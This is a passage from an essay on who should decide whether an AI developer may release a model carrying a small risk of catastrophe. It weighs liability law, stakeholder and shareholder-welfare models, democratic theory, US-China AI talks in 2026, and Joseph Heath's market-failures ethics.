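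The value of the harm matters as much. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the harm is $100 trillion. At $1 million per life, the harm is $10 trillion, the expected cost is $1 billion, and the developer should release. Economists usually derive such values from what people will pay to reduce a risk, and these values tend to be lower in poorer countries. Someone who applies them country by country could approve a release because many of the people it might kill are poor. The formula is consistent either way, so it satisfies the single-objective argument, but the important decision is how to value those lives. Heath thinks expertise cannot settle disagreements of this sort.

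Some people would also reject the method, perhaps because they think a $2 billion gain cannot justify even a very small chance of killing ten million people, or that an average is a poor guide to so large a loss. Those are further choices about f that Jensen's argument does not settle.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell explains when a society should let people sue after an accident and when it should make safety rules beforehand. He compares the two on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the whole harm, whether the victims are likely to sue, and how much each system costs to run. He thinks knowledge and running costs usually favour lawsuits, because a company generally knows its own business better than officials do and courts have to act only when something goes wrong. Rules work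 better when injurers cannot pay for the whole harm or are unlikely to be sued.

In the release example, the developer could pay for only 0.5 per cent of the harm. It might also avoid being sued, because investigators might never connect an epidemic to a model that one anonymous person had used, or because the courts no longer functioned. Rules for a handful of developers may also cost little to administer. The developer's better knowledge still counts in favour of liability, though it may know little more than anyone else about the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

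Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains how an injurer behaves when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. The injurer treats any loss greater than its assets as equal to its assets, so it takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities too often. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay. The developer in the example treats a $100 trillion loss as a $500 billion one. A negligence rule, under which the developer pays only if it was careless, doesn't help here. The developer could avoid all liability by finishing the tests, but it would give up $2 billion to save $50 million.

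Liability can still encourage some precautions. If a $10 million test would halve the added risk, it would save the developer $25 million in expected damages, and the developer would run it without being told to. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, recommends combining liability with regulation because officials cannot easily tell how dangerous each firm is. A uniform standard will therefore be too strict for some firms and too lenient for others. A moderate standard can require some care from every firm, while the threat of lawsuits gives the more dangerous ones a reason to do more.

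A government could also charge the developer $10 billion for releasing early. The developer could afford this charge, though not the damages from a catastrophe, and would choose to wait. But officials would need to know the probability and monetary value of the harm to set the charge, and a developer that supplied the estimates would have a strong interest in making them low. Shavell's analysis thus supports having a public body decide in advance about this kind of risk, but doesn't show how that body would get the information it needs.

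### Firms that count their customers and workers

Magill and colleagues start from this lack of information and reach a conclusion more favourable to stakeholder theory. They study risks that a firm can reduce by spending money, for example on maintenance or quality control. Officials would find it hard to subsidise this spending because, from outside the firm, it looks like ordinary production costs. People close to the firm know more, so Magill and colleagues model what happens if the firm itself takes these people's interests into account.

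Their motivating example is a desert town with a single seller of fresh food, which spoils on very hot days. Suppose the seller earns $1,000 on a day when the food keeps, and the townspeople value what they buy at $600 more than they pay. Better refrigeration would raise the share of good days from 90 to 95 per cent and cost $60 a day. The seller won't buy it, because it would bring in only $50 more a day on average before paying for it. Including the benefit to the townspeople, the gain would be $80 a day, which is more than the refrigeration costs.

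In the full model, the firm is large enough that its success or failure affects the price of its product and its workers' wages. Magill and colleagues prove that if it maximises profit, it spends too little on making a good outcome more likely. If it is the only firm in its market and maximises the combined benefit to customers, workers and shareholders, the result is Pareto optimal. Its monopoly does not prevent this, because it has no reason to raise prices when its customers' losses count as much as its shareholders' gains.

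With several firms, the same objective leads to too much spending, because a firm that counts everything its customers would lose if it failed ignores the extra output its rivals would then produce for them. In the model, giving customers and workers a little less weight than shareholders improves the outcome, under a further assumption about how rivals respond. But it isn't obvious how a manager would find the right weight.

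The article suggests giving managers a number to maximise by creating tradable rights to buy from the firm or to work for it. The price of a right to work there would measure how much better the job is than the alternatives. This works well when workers are alike, but when they differ, the price reflects what the job is worth to the worker who values it least and understates the benefit to the rest. A manager who could secretly divert money would also need a larger bonus for success than in a profit-maximising firm, so the agency problem may get worse.

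The model does not cover people who never trade with the firm. Magill and colleagues say that the stakeholders must be well-defined groups close to the firm, and that government can deal better with harms to people spread widely across the economy. Tradable rights would not help the farmer in Bolivia, because a right to buy from a firm has a price only if people without one have to go elsewhere, and nobody can be excluded from a danger that reaches everyone.

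So a model that supports balancing within the firm still leaves risks that fall on everyone to the state, as Jensen does. But if officials cannot tell useful safety spending from ordinary engineering when customers are at risk, as the article argues, they will have the same trouble when the whole world is at risk. The article's model has no outsiders, so it offers no answer for harms that are too dispersed for the firm to handle and too hard for officials to observe. Access to a developer's test results would help officials observe such harms, but no comparable step would let a developer represent everyone exposed.

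### Putting strangers into the sum

Fleurbaey and Ponthière (2023), in *The Stakeholder Corporation and Social Welfare*, do include people outside the firm. They write the firm's total contribution to society as

TC = ΣWTP − ΣWTA − V(E).

ΣWTP is the most that customers would pay for the firm's products, and ΣWTA is the least that workers and other suppliers would accept for their contributions. V(E), which is separate from Jensen's V, is the value of the harm the firm does through its externalities, including harm to people not yet born.

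Prices and wages do not appear in the formula because they only move money between the parties. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for a subscription and pays $60. The firm pays $40 of that to its workers and suppliers, who would have accepted $30, and keeps $20. The customer gains $40, the workers and suppliers gain $10 and the firm gains $20. The total is $70, which equals the $100 the customer would have paid minus the $30 the workers and suppliers would have accepted. If the subscription also does $80 of harm to strangers, the world is $10 worse off, even though everyone in the deal gains.

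Jensen would ask how a manager could measure these gains. Fleurbaey and Ponthière answer that she doesn't have to measure those of customers and suppliers. She should instead maximise profit while treating current prices and wages as fixed. In practice, she keeps hiring as long as another worker's output, sold at current prices, would bring in more than the current wage. An ordinary firm with market power stops sooner, because selling more would lower its price. The manager can therefore still use profit to guide her decisions, and others can check whether she followed the rule. To enforce it, Fleurbaey and Ponthière tentatively propose giving stakeholders only the power to report departures from it. They also note the irony that the rule resembles the restraint Heath recommends, since Heath is so negative about the stakeholder approach.

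Of the three models, this is probably the best reply to Jensen, but it does not extend to strangers. A manager can learn something from market prices about what her customers and workers want, but not what the Bolivian farmer would accept for a small chance of dying in an epidemic. To account for wider harms, she has to subtract an amount for the damage from her profit, as a Pigouvian tax would. She must do this both when she runs the firm and when she decides whether to enter a market, and she may have to give up a profitable product. In the release example, she would subtract $10 billion from $2 billion and wait, but somebody first has to supply the $10 billion figure.

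Including everyone also means counting gains that the example left out. Suppose customers would gain a further $10 billion from having the model several months earlier. The total gain would then be $12 billion, more than the expected harm, so under the formula the company should release the model. Many of the people who bear the risk would get none of that benefit. The basic formula doesn't account for this because it counts every dollar equally, whoever gains or loses it. An alternative version gives more weight to people for whom money matters more, but managers have no obvious authority to choose those weights for the world.

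The model also supports Jensen's prediction about rivals. Unless customers or suppliers have special ethical preferences, ordinary profit-maximising firms have an advantage over responsible ones, even though society would be better off if only responsible firms entered the market. In *Why corporate purpose matters*, Fleurbaey therefore asks how to implement the stakeholder approach in an economy that pushes most firms to maximise profit. A law that charged every firm the same amount for the same harm would remove at least the part of the ordinary firm's advantage that comes from not paying for harm.

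### Letting shareholders vote

Shareholders may want a company to give up some profit to avoid doing harm. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that people who buy electric cars because of pollution may want the companies they own to pollute less too. They agree with Friedman that shareholders can give to charity themselves, but argue that this is not enough when the same activity produces both the profit and the damage. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who care about the killings might achieve more by stopping the sales than by spending the profits on gun control.

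A dangerous AI release would be a strong case of this. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the shareholders cannot use their dividends to undo it. Hart and Zingales make this point about individuals. They have separate doubts about government, because politics is inefficient and some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a rule. But a government that acted only after the release could not undo the epidemic either, which is a reason for somebody to decide beforehand.

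In the model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but damages other people. Each shareholder gives some weight, λ, to that damage, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight, and votes for the clean action if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd,

where π is profit and d is the damage. Suppose the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A shareholder votes clean only if λ is more than 5/6. In the AI example, the extra profit is $2 billion and the expected damage is $10 billion, so any shareholder with a λ above 1/5 would vote to keep testing. People who give strangers only a quarter of full weight would stop the release. If they believed that the chance was 1 in 100,000, however, the damage would be $1 billion and even a perfectly altruistic shareholder would vote to release.

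Without a shareholder vote, a company may do things that most of its owners dislike. Suppose a clean company is worth $100 and would be worth $150 if it turned dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120. Each small shareholder thinks her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and sells. A well-meaning bidder would not reverse the change, because he would lose $50 by buying the company for $150 and making it clean again. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. They grant that American takeover law and company defences have reduced it, but think it may persist where boards wrongly believe they must maximise market value.

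The effect of competition is less clear in Hart and Zingales's model than in Fleurbaey and Ponthière's. If prices fall so low that clean production is no longer profitable, dirty production earns less too, so shareholders lose less by closing the company. With only two companies, though, the clean one may lose its market to a dirtier rival, resulting in more damage than if it had stayed. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway. Frontier developers, which are few and watch each other closely, are more like the two-company case.

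The model assumes that the damage falls on others, possibly abroad, and not directly on shareholders, so it includes people who never trade with the company. But these people count only as much as the shareholders care about them, and they have no vote. Hart and Zingales accept that Friedman would be right if governments fully dealt with externalities through laws and regulations, but they think this is implausible. Their proposal answers his complaint that executives spend other people's money without permission, at least for shareholders in the majority. Owners who vote to keep testing give up their own $2 billion, but if they vote to release, they accept a risk mostly on behalf of people who own no shares, and for that they would still need someone else's permission.

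## Whether any state can speak for everyone exposed

The shareholders of an AI developer cannot accept a risk on behalf of strangers. Step 5 of the case for leaving the balancing to public bodies depends on a legislature having the standing to do so. A legislature has a mandate from its own voters, but an epidemic engineered with a Californian AI model would also kill people who have no vote in the United States and affect people not yet born.

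### Giving a vote to everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It explains why it seems undemocratic for one town to vote to pipe its sewage to the next town's beach. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle, taken strictly, gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

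A narrower reading, which gives a vote only to people the decision actually puts at risk, is circular because nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the vote. Suppose Californians alone vote on whether to license a dangerous model. If they approve it, the decision puts a farmer in Bolivia at risk, so she should have had a vote. If they refuse, it doesn't put her at risk, so she had no claim to take part.

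Goodin's *Democratically Binding* (2011) extends the vote to anyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, with "one big global democracy" as the ideal. It counts every possible agenda because a legislature that debates only tax breaks for data centres, for example, has in effect decided not to debate a ban on exporting models.

Goodin thinks that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will vote at random and not affect the result. But random votes rarely cancel out exactly. If eight billion people voted at random, the gap between the two sides would typically be tens of thousands of votes, enough to outweigh a village of 300 voting on its own well. This is hardly a problem for a risk that reaches everyone, though, because everyone has something at stake.

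Heath objects that the wide definition of a stakeholder includes everybody, and this argument raises the same objection for states. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then cannot settle which people should decide together, which was its original purpose. By Heath's reasoning about managers, a national legislature would have to pass the weighing of everyone's interests to a world electorate, which does not exist. The two cases differ in that an election could in principle count eight billion people's votes, but a list of those people is no use to a manager who has to take somebody's side.

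Some philosophers would give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* suggests that this best fits a view of democracy as adding up interests, and Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, examine how this could work. Warren, in *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle*, ties the strength of people's claims to their essential interests in self-determination and self-development. Under these versions, Bolivians would have no say in a Californian parking dispute, but they would have a say in a decision that might cause a pandemic, because the Bolivian farmer could lose her life, which is the most an American could lose.

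A defender of national legislatures could instead take existing peoples as given and hold that democracy concerns only how each one governs itself. Goodin rejects this because it leaves no democratic objection to a country that denies women or the working class the vote. The shareholders of an AI developer could also use the same reasoning to claim a right to decide for people outside the company, since they too are a group with a settled membership.

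*Defining the demos* offers a more promising alternative, which is to limit what a people may do to outsiders instead of giving outsiders a vote. Individuals may run their own lives as long as they do not injure others, and a similar restriction could apply to a whole people. Goodpaster made much the same proposal for managers. The limit is clear enough when one country poisons another's river. But when an activity carries a small chance of catastrophe, somebody has to decide how large a chance counts as an injury, and a government that decides this for itself is judging its own case.

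No change in the voting rules could help people who do not exist yet. Goodin considers giving them guardians, as the law does for children. This works for the near future, because parents know their children and want them to do well. But if everyone has two children, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, 300 years later. (Goodin gives 256, which is only eight doublings.) Few people could feel a special responsibility for that many strangers, each of whom has just as many other ancestors from the same generation.

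Goodin therefore prefers legal duties, perhaps with a Commissioner for the Future who could complain when the state breached them. A majority could ignore the commissioner or abolish the office, but Goodin says doing either would be undemocratic even if most people voted for it. On his account, legislatures have a duty to future people even though future people have given them no mandate.

Goodin grants that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited. People who have the vote also tend to resist sharing it, because each new voter dilutes their power. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 then wanted to preserve institutions they had earlier attacked. The people they left out at least lived in the same country and could make trouble there, while the Bolivian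 farmer has no comparable way to put pressure on Congress.

### What a host government counts

A government that served its own citizens faithfully could still give too little weight to the risk to everyone else. In the previous section's release example, the developer gains $2 billion by skipping tests, and a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of harm. Suppose the whole $2 billion stays in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's people, and the harm falls evenly on people everywhere. A government that counted only harm to Americans would count $4 trillion of the $100 trillion.

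| Who decides, and what they count | Added chance of catastrophe at which release breaks even |
|---|---|
| The developer, counting only its own assets | 1 in 250 |
| The host government, counting its own citizens | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same government, if it also values a lead over rival states at $10 billion | about 1 in 330 |
| Somebody who counts everyone | 1 in 50,000 |

The government is stricter than the developer because its citizens could lose far more than the company owns. But it would still accept 25 times as much risk as someone who counted everyone's losses. If the harm fell in proportion to income instead of population, Americans would bear about a quarter of it, and the government would refuse any risk above 1 in 12,500.

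Strategic advantage can make the government less careful than the company. If officials valued the lead at more than $14 billion, they would approve releases that the developer would find too dangerous, since the developer has no reason of its own to consider national power. The numbers are invented, but officials do give the lead considerable weight. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Donald Trump said at a White House meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

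If Bessent is right, the American lead also protects people in other countries, so a government that counts it is not simply favouring its own citizens. But Chinese officials could say the same about their own laboratories, and the two countries cannot both be ahead. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cited the South China Morning Post. He would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, but not AI progress as a whole.

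### Why a partial mandate may still be better than none

The table also contains the best reply on behalf of states. A government that blocks a pandemic-capable model to protect Americans also protects Bolivians, because the same decision covers both. As long as it does not value the strategic lead too highly, it will block some releases that the developer would have made, and foreigners will benefit even though they had no say.

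Elections, courts and published reasons make this protection more dependable. Voters who share the danger can remove a government that neglects it. A court can make officials follow the law, and where a regulator has to publish its reasons, a scientist in La Paz can read them and point out a mistake. The farmer cannot remove anyone, but these checks still give her some protection, and more than she gets from a manager who approves a release by private memorandum.

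Opinion surveys provide only limited evidence for this comparison. If most respondents to a poll trusted their government more than AI companies to manage the dangers of AI, that would be some evidence that people would accept and obey a public regulator. It would not establish the regulator's right to decide, just as a patient's complete trust in a surgeon does not entitle her to operate without consent. The wording of the question also matters, because people who trust neither side can still say they trust one more, and people who trust officials to inspect a laboratory may not want them to decide how much risk is acceptable. A poll of Americans would also leave out people abroad who are exposed to the risks but have no vote in American elections.

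A state can also offer to bind every company on its territory in exchange for the same promise from another state, which no single company can do. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, a harm that also crossed every border.

A treaty would change the calculation in the release example. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people. If each counted the other's citizens as its own, they would count $20 trillion of harm and refuse any release that added more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The strategic lead would no longer count as a benefit, because whatever one country gained from it the other would lose. This assumes that each could check whether the other was complying, which may be difficult when the dangerous work happens inside a data centre.

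### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit later that month, they announced a further exchange for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue", but both described their purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which does not oblige either government to restrain a developer.

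Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

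The channel also depends on national rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo pointed out that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree which ones to pass on. An American official cannot warn Beijing about an escaped agent if the developer has not told Washington. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

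Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported in more general terms that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. The understanding was not put in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. It also would not cover a developer's decision to release a commercial model. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

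The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. In December, The Free Press Journal reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents companies must report.

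Those steps would help each government learn sooner about dangers to its own people. The other four-fifths of humanity would still depend on what Washington and Beijing chose to pass on. Bolivia's government is not a party to the dialogue, and the September announcements don't provide for warning it.

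## What companies owe when the law is missing

Even with a warning channel between Washington and Beijing, an AI developer's managers would have to decide whether to release a risky model or wait if no government had ruled on the release. A company's residual duty is what it owes outsiders when the law that should protect them is missing or incomplete. On Friedman's view this duty is small, because managers may do what is profitable as long as they compete openly and without fraud. Heath agrees that managers should work for the shareholders, but he thinks the justification for doing so also limits how they may do it.

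### Why the permission to seek profit has limits

Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, compares business with sport. If one runner trains three hours a day, the others have to do the same to keep their places. When they all train equally, the most talented runner still wins, so the extra training gains the runners nothing as a group. But spectators see faster races. Price competition works similarly. Two bakers with unsold bread each have a reason to cut the price, and if one does, the other must follow. Both earn less, but customers get cheaper bread, and the price reflects how scarce bread is.

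People usually disapprove of someone who sets out to gain at another person's expense. A baker may do this to her rival because the rest of society benefits, but only by methods that produce that benefit. Heath describes a case from Hungary in 1994, soon after the government privatised food production. Paprika makers ground up old paint, much of it containing lead, and added it to the spice to improve its colour. Customers couldn't see the lead, so the makers who cheated had an advantage and honest ones were under pressure to copy them. After an epidemic of lead poisoning, officials had to pull all the paprika in the country from the shelves and destroy it. The makers were competing hard, but in a way that benefited nobody.

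This leads to the market failures approach, which holds that a firm may seek profit but must not exploit a market failure to do so, even where the law allows it. A factory that saves money by dumping its waste has moved a cost onto its neighbours without reducing it, so its low price is no longer evidence that it produces cheaply.

This gives the duty a different source from Goodpaster's account, which derived it from the ordinary duties of shareholders. Heath finds that source implausible because competition does exempt managers from some of those duties. Managers may bargain hard, and investors may pull their money out of a failing firm even if this harms the town around it. But the exemption exists for the benefits of competition, and endangering strangers produces none of them. Goodpaster and Heath would therefore both object to a developer that saved money by exposing outsiders to an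 epidemic.

### Why a rule may be missing

Most of the worst ways to compete are already illegal, so the duty matters mainly where the law has gaps. Heath's example is a food labelled "now fat free" that never contained any fat. The label is literally true, but it sells the product only because customers know less than the manufacturer. Truth-in-advertising laws forbid deceptive claims, but a rule that also caught every misleading truth would be difficult or impossible to draft. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2024) cites further reasons for such gaps from Heath's 2014 book. Officials often lack the information to write a good rule, and enforcing one can cost more than it saves. In such cases, Heath writes, firms "should behave as though market conditions were perfectly competitive".

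These are reasons why a law might never be worth making, but a law that is worth making may also be late. Heath notes in a parenthesis that some misleading advertising is legal "simply because legislators have not yet gotten around to prohibiting it." So he thinks the duty also holds during regulatory lag, although he says little about how to follow it then. The manager of the food company can easily guess what a sensible legislature would say about the label, but the managers of an AI developer may have no idea what it would say about a new model, since the experts who would advise the legislature disagree.

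Companies sometimes cause the gap in the law. Oil companies fought the ban on leaded petrol, and American car makers lobbied against compulsory seat belts and catalytic converters. Heath calls this doubly unethical, because the firms exploited a market failure and then spent money to preserve it. He adds a rule that companies should not oppose legal changes meant to correct a market failure. A developer that had lobbied against a safety law could therefore hardly defend a release on the grounds that no law forbids it. The rule is less clear when a bill has a good aim but would work badly. For example, a licensing scheme for AI might be meant to prevent epidemics but mostly protect the largest companies from competition, and someone could oppose it in good faith.

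Other gaps come from the wording of a law. Athletes without asthma can take asthma medicine before a race to improve their breathing, and officials allow it because they cannot tell which athletes need it. Heath regards this as gaming the rules, which a good sport refuses to do. Suppose a safety law covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer that found a way to build an equally dangerous model with slightly less would be in the same position as those athletes.

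### Three ways to respond

Suppose no law covers the release of a new model, and the developer's tests suggest that it could help someone make a pathogen but could also bring a cancer drug forward by two years.

The managers could balance the interests on the public's behalf. They would estimate the benefits and the danger, decide how much each should count, and release the model if the benefits outweighed the danger. In the earlier release example, they would compare the gains to the company and its customers with $10 billion of expected harm to outsiders.

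Managers could instead observe a fixed limit and ask only whether the model gives an untrained person serious help with a pathogen. If it did, they would not release it, no matter how much money or medical progress they had to give up. If it didn't, they would go back to pursuing profit. Heath's rules mostly have this form, since they forbid certain actions and otherwise let managers compete.

Or the developer could hold the model back until a public body with the authority to decide had seen the test results and approved the release. The law requires drug companies to do this, but the developer would be doing it voluntarily.

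Heath's comparison of a manager to a defence attorney helps to separate the three. An attorney who arrives in court and finds no judge could decide the case herself, argue it anyway while keeping to her profession's code of conduct, or ask for an adjournment.

### Balancing on the public's behalf

The best-known case for letting companies do some governing comes from Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, in articles published in 2007 and 2011. They call the idea political corporate social responsibility. They argued that globalisation had undermined the traditional division of labour, in which firms make money and states provide public goods. A multinational can produce in countries whose governments are unable or unwilling to enforce labour and environmental rules, and there is no world government to enforce them instead. Many companies had already begun to fill the gap, for example by joining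 environmental groups in the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for timber.

Scherer and Palazzo wanted managers to settle such matters in public. They drew on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that political decisions become legitimate through open discussion among the people they affect. An AI developer that followed their advice might publish its test results, invite scientists and citizens' groups from many countries to respond, and answer their objections before releasing anything. This would probably expose some mistakes. But eight billion people cannot take part in a discussion, so somebody has to choose the participants. If the participants still disagree, the developer decides how much weight to give the Bolivian farmer's safety.

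Sandrine Blanc and Ismael Al-Amoudi reached a related view in 2013 from the work of John Rawls. Rawls applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the main institutions that distribute rights, opportunities and income. Blanc and Al-Amoudi argued that as welfare states have weakened, some corporate institutions have become part of this structure. If workers can get medical insurance only through their employer, for instance, the rules of that insurance affect their lives much as a public scheme's would. This is a good reason to judge powerful companies by principles of justice, but it doesn't follow that their managers should decide what justice requires. It could equally support giving the public more control over these companies.

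Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty made a similar criticism of Scherer and Palazzo in 2018. They distinguished a functionary, who carries out a task and answers to others for it, from a supervising authority, which holds others to account. A company that helps write the standards for its own industry acts as a supervising authority, even though the original worry was that nobody supervised the company. Hussain and Moriarty would therefore keep companies out of policymaking and leave it to organisations that pass a test of how well they represent people politically.

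Their criticism applies especially strongly to AI. The developer already controls the model and most of the information about it. If it also decides how much strangers' lives are worth, it gains another power for which it is not accountable to them. Holding a public discussion does little to change this if the developer organises it and can overrule it.

### Do fixed limits work in real markets?

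A company that keeps to a limit seems to claim less for itself, since it does not have to put a value on anyone's life. Critics of Heath's market failures approach doubt that its limits can be justified, or even followed, in real markets. Heath replies to a number of objections in his 2023 book *Ethics for Capitalists*, according to Mejia and Mass (2024) in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*. The criticisms below concern the earlier version of his approach.

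Heath derives his rules from perfect competition, in which nobody has market power, everybody has full information, and there are no externalities such as pollution. No real market meets these conditions. Steinberg (2017) argues in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* that the approach therefore does not apply to the world managers work in. Moriarty reached much the same conclusion in 2019. Endörfer and Larue connect his argument with Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best, which holds that if one condition for an efficient market fails, meeting more of the others may make matters worse.

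Suppose a town's only cement maker keeps its price high and sells 100 tonnes a week. If it stopped exploiting its market power, it would sell 200 tonnes, and customers would value the extra cement at $20 a tonne more than it cost to make. But other firms' lorries would carry the extra cement, and their exhaust would do $30 of harm per tonne, which nobody pays for. Each week the town would gain $2,000 and lose $3,000, so a manager who obeyed Heath's rule about market power would leave it $1,000 worse off.

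Heath has used the theory himself, in a reply to the philosopher David Gauthier. Gauthier had argued that a perfectly competitive market has no need of morality, and Heath replied that an economy close to perfect competition may still be far from efficient. The same reply counts against his own rules. Endörfer and Larue note that he has discussed the problem at length, and quote his view that market failures are "almost always bad". If he is right, the cement maker is an exception and the rules are still sensible guides.

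The theory of the second best removes a general presumption, but it still allows particular cases to be examined. People can see that lead in paprika is bad without a theorem about the whole economy. A serious chance of a catastrophe is similar, because the harm could be so large that other market imperfections would rarely outweigh it. Steinberg and Moriarty's objection therefore damages Heath's rules on tariffs or market power more than it damages a rule against endangering everyone.

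Endörfer and Larue argue that the approach is either too demanding or too weak. They consider a firm that can make its product more cheaply by dumping toxic waste in a river, and whose customers live downstream. The efficient amount of pollution may not be zero, because the customers might prefer some pollution and lower prices. To find the right amount, the firm would need to know how much each customer minds the pollution, and it could learn that only from a perfect market. Rauterberg's summary of Heath's rule has the same difficulty. He writes that managers should not pollute "beyond what is socially desirable", but a manager has to weigh the harm from pollution against the benefits to find that limit.

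Heath replies, in a passage Endörfer and Larue quote, that the demands cannot be too onerous in principle because they only describe how a capitalist economy is supposed to work. This answers a manager who complains that the rules cost too much, but doesn't help one who is willing to follow them and lacks the information. Heath also allows for weaker rules where full compliance is unrealistic, but Endörfer and Larue object that he does not say how weak they may be. If they are weak enough, companies could carry on as before.

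Heath could give up the aim of full efficiency and ask only that every exchange benefit both parties. Endörfer and Larue think this would make the approach too weak. A monopolist's customers pay too much, but they are still better off than if they could not buy the product, so the exchange would pass this test. The developer's release would also pass, since the company and its customers both gain from it. Its effect on the farmer would not count, because she takes no part in the exchange.

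Endörfer and Larue's remaining criticism is that Heath's approach would permit serious harm even if markets were perfect. In their example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. Customers switch to Bob's new blue apples, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves. Endörfer and Larue stipulate that the customers gain nothing from the change. Both the old and the new situation are Pareto efficient, and nobody has exploited a market failure, so nobody has broken Heath's rules. Translators who lost their income to a new AI model would be in Ann's position. Heath can reply that the government could redistribute money to Ann. But then Bob may lose more in tax than he gained, and Heath defends markets by arguing that everyone gains from them.

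This shows that people in business owe each other more than avoiding market failures. This point matters less for the risk of an epidemic, because that risk reaches people directly and not through prices. Such harm is an ordinary externality, and Heath's rules already forbid a company to profit from it.

Endörfer and Larue end by proposing a narrower rule, that companies should avoid market failures that will foreseeably do serious harm to other people, because such harm leaves them worse off without consent or compensation. This is a firmer basis for limiting AI releases than Heath's, since it doesn't depend on whether the whole economy could ever be efficient. But it also involves some weighing. They think workers might reasonably accept mildly dirty air in return for good jobs at the local steel mill, and that the balance of burdens and benefits determines how much harm is acceptable.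 They suggest that regulation can settle which harms to tolerate, but this doesn't help a company whose regulator has not yet decided.

### A limit on catastrophic risk

A developer might adopt the rule "impose no catastrophic risk" to avoid having to balance interests. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost any advanced model, because nobody can show that the chance of catastrophe is zero. The developer therefore needs a limit, such as a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who prefers one in ten million is willing to give up more medical progress for more safety, so the developer can't choose a limit without weighing the two.

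However, somebody else can do the weighing before the particular decision arises. Legislators who set a speed limit weigh road deaths against journey times, and drivers then only have to follow the limit. If a public body had set the limit at one in a million, the developer's managers could apply it without asking what a life is worth or how many patients are waiting for the drug. An unusually profitable model would not qualify for an exception. Outsiders could also check compliance with a limit more easily than whether a manager had weighed everything fairly. A company that writes its own limit loses much of this advantage, because it has done the weighing itself and can change the limit when it becomes expensive.

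Managers also cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe directly. In the release example, honest people could disagree about it by a factor of ten, which is enough to put the same model on either side of the line. A more practical limit would depend on something the developer can observe. For example, the developer could ask volunteers with no training in biology to plan a harmless laboratory task that resembles the dangerous one, giving half of them the model and the other half only a search engine. If the model made a large difference, the developer would not release it. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a large difference, and the test may miss dangers that nobody thought of. But most of the remaining questions are technical, and the developer's staff are fairly well placed to answer them. Heath makes a similar point about ordinary firms, whose managers usually know best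 whether they have lowered a cost or only moved it onto somebody else.

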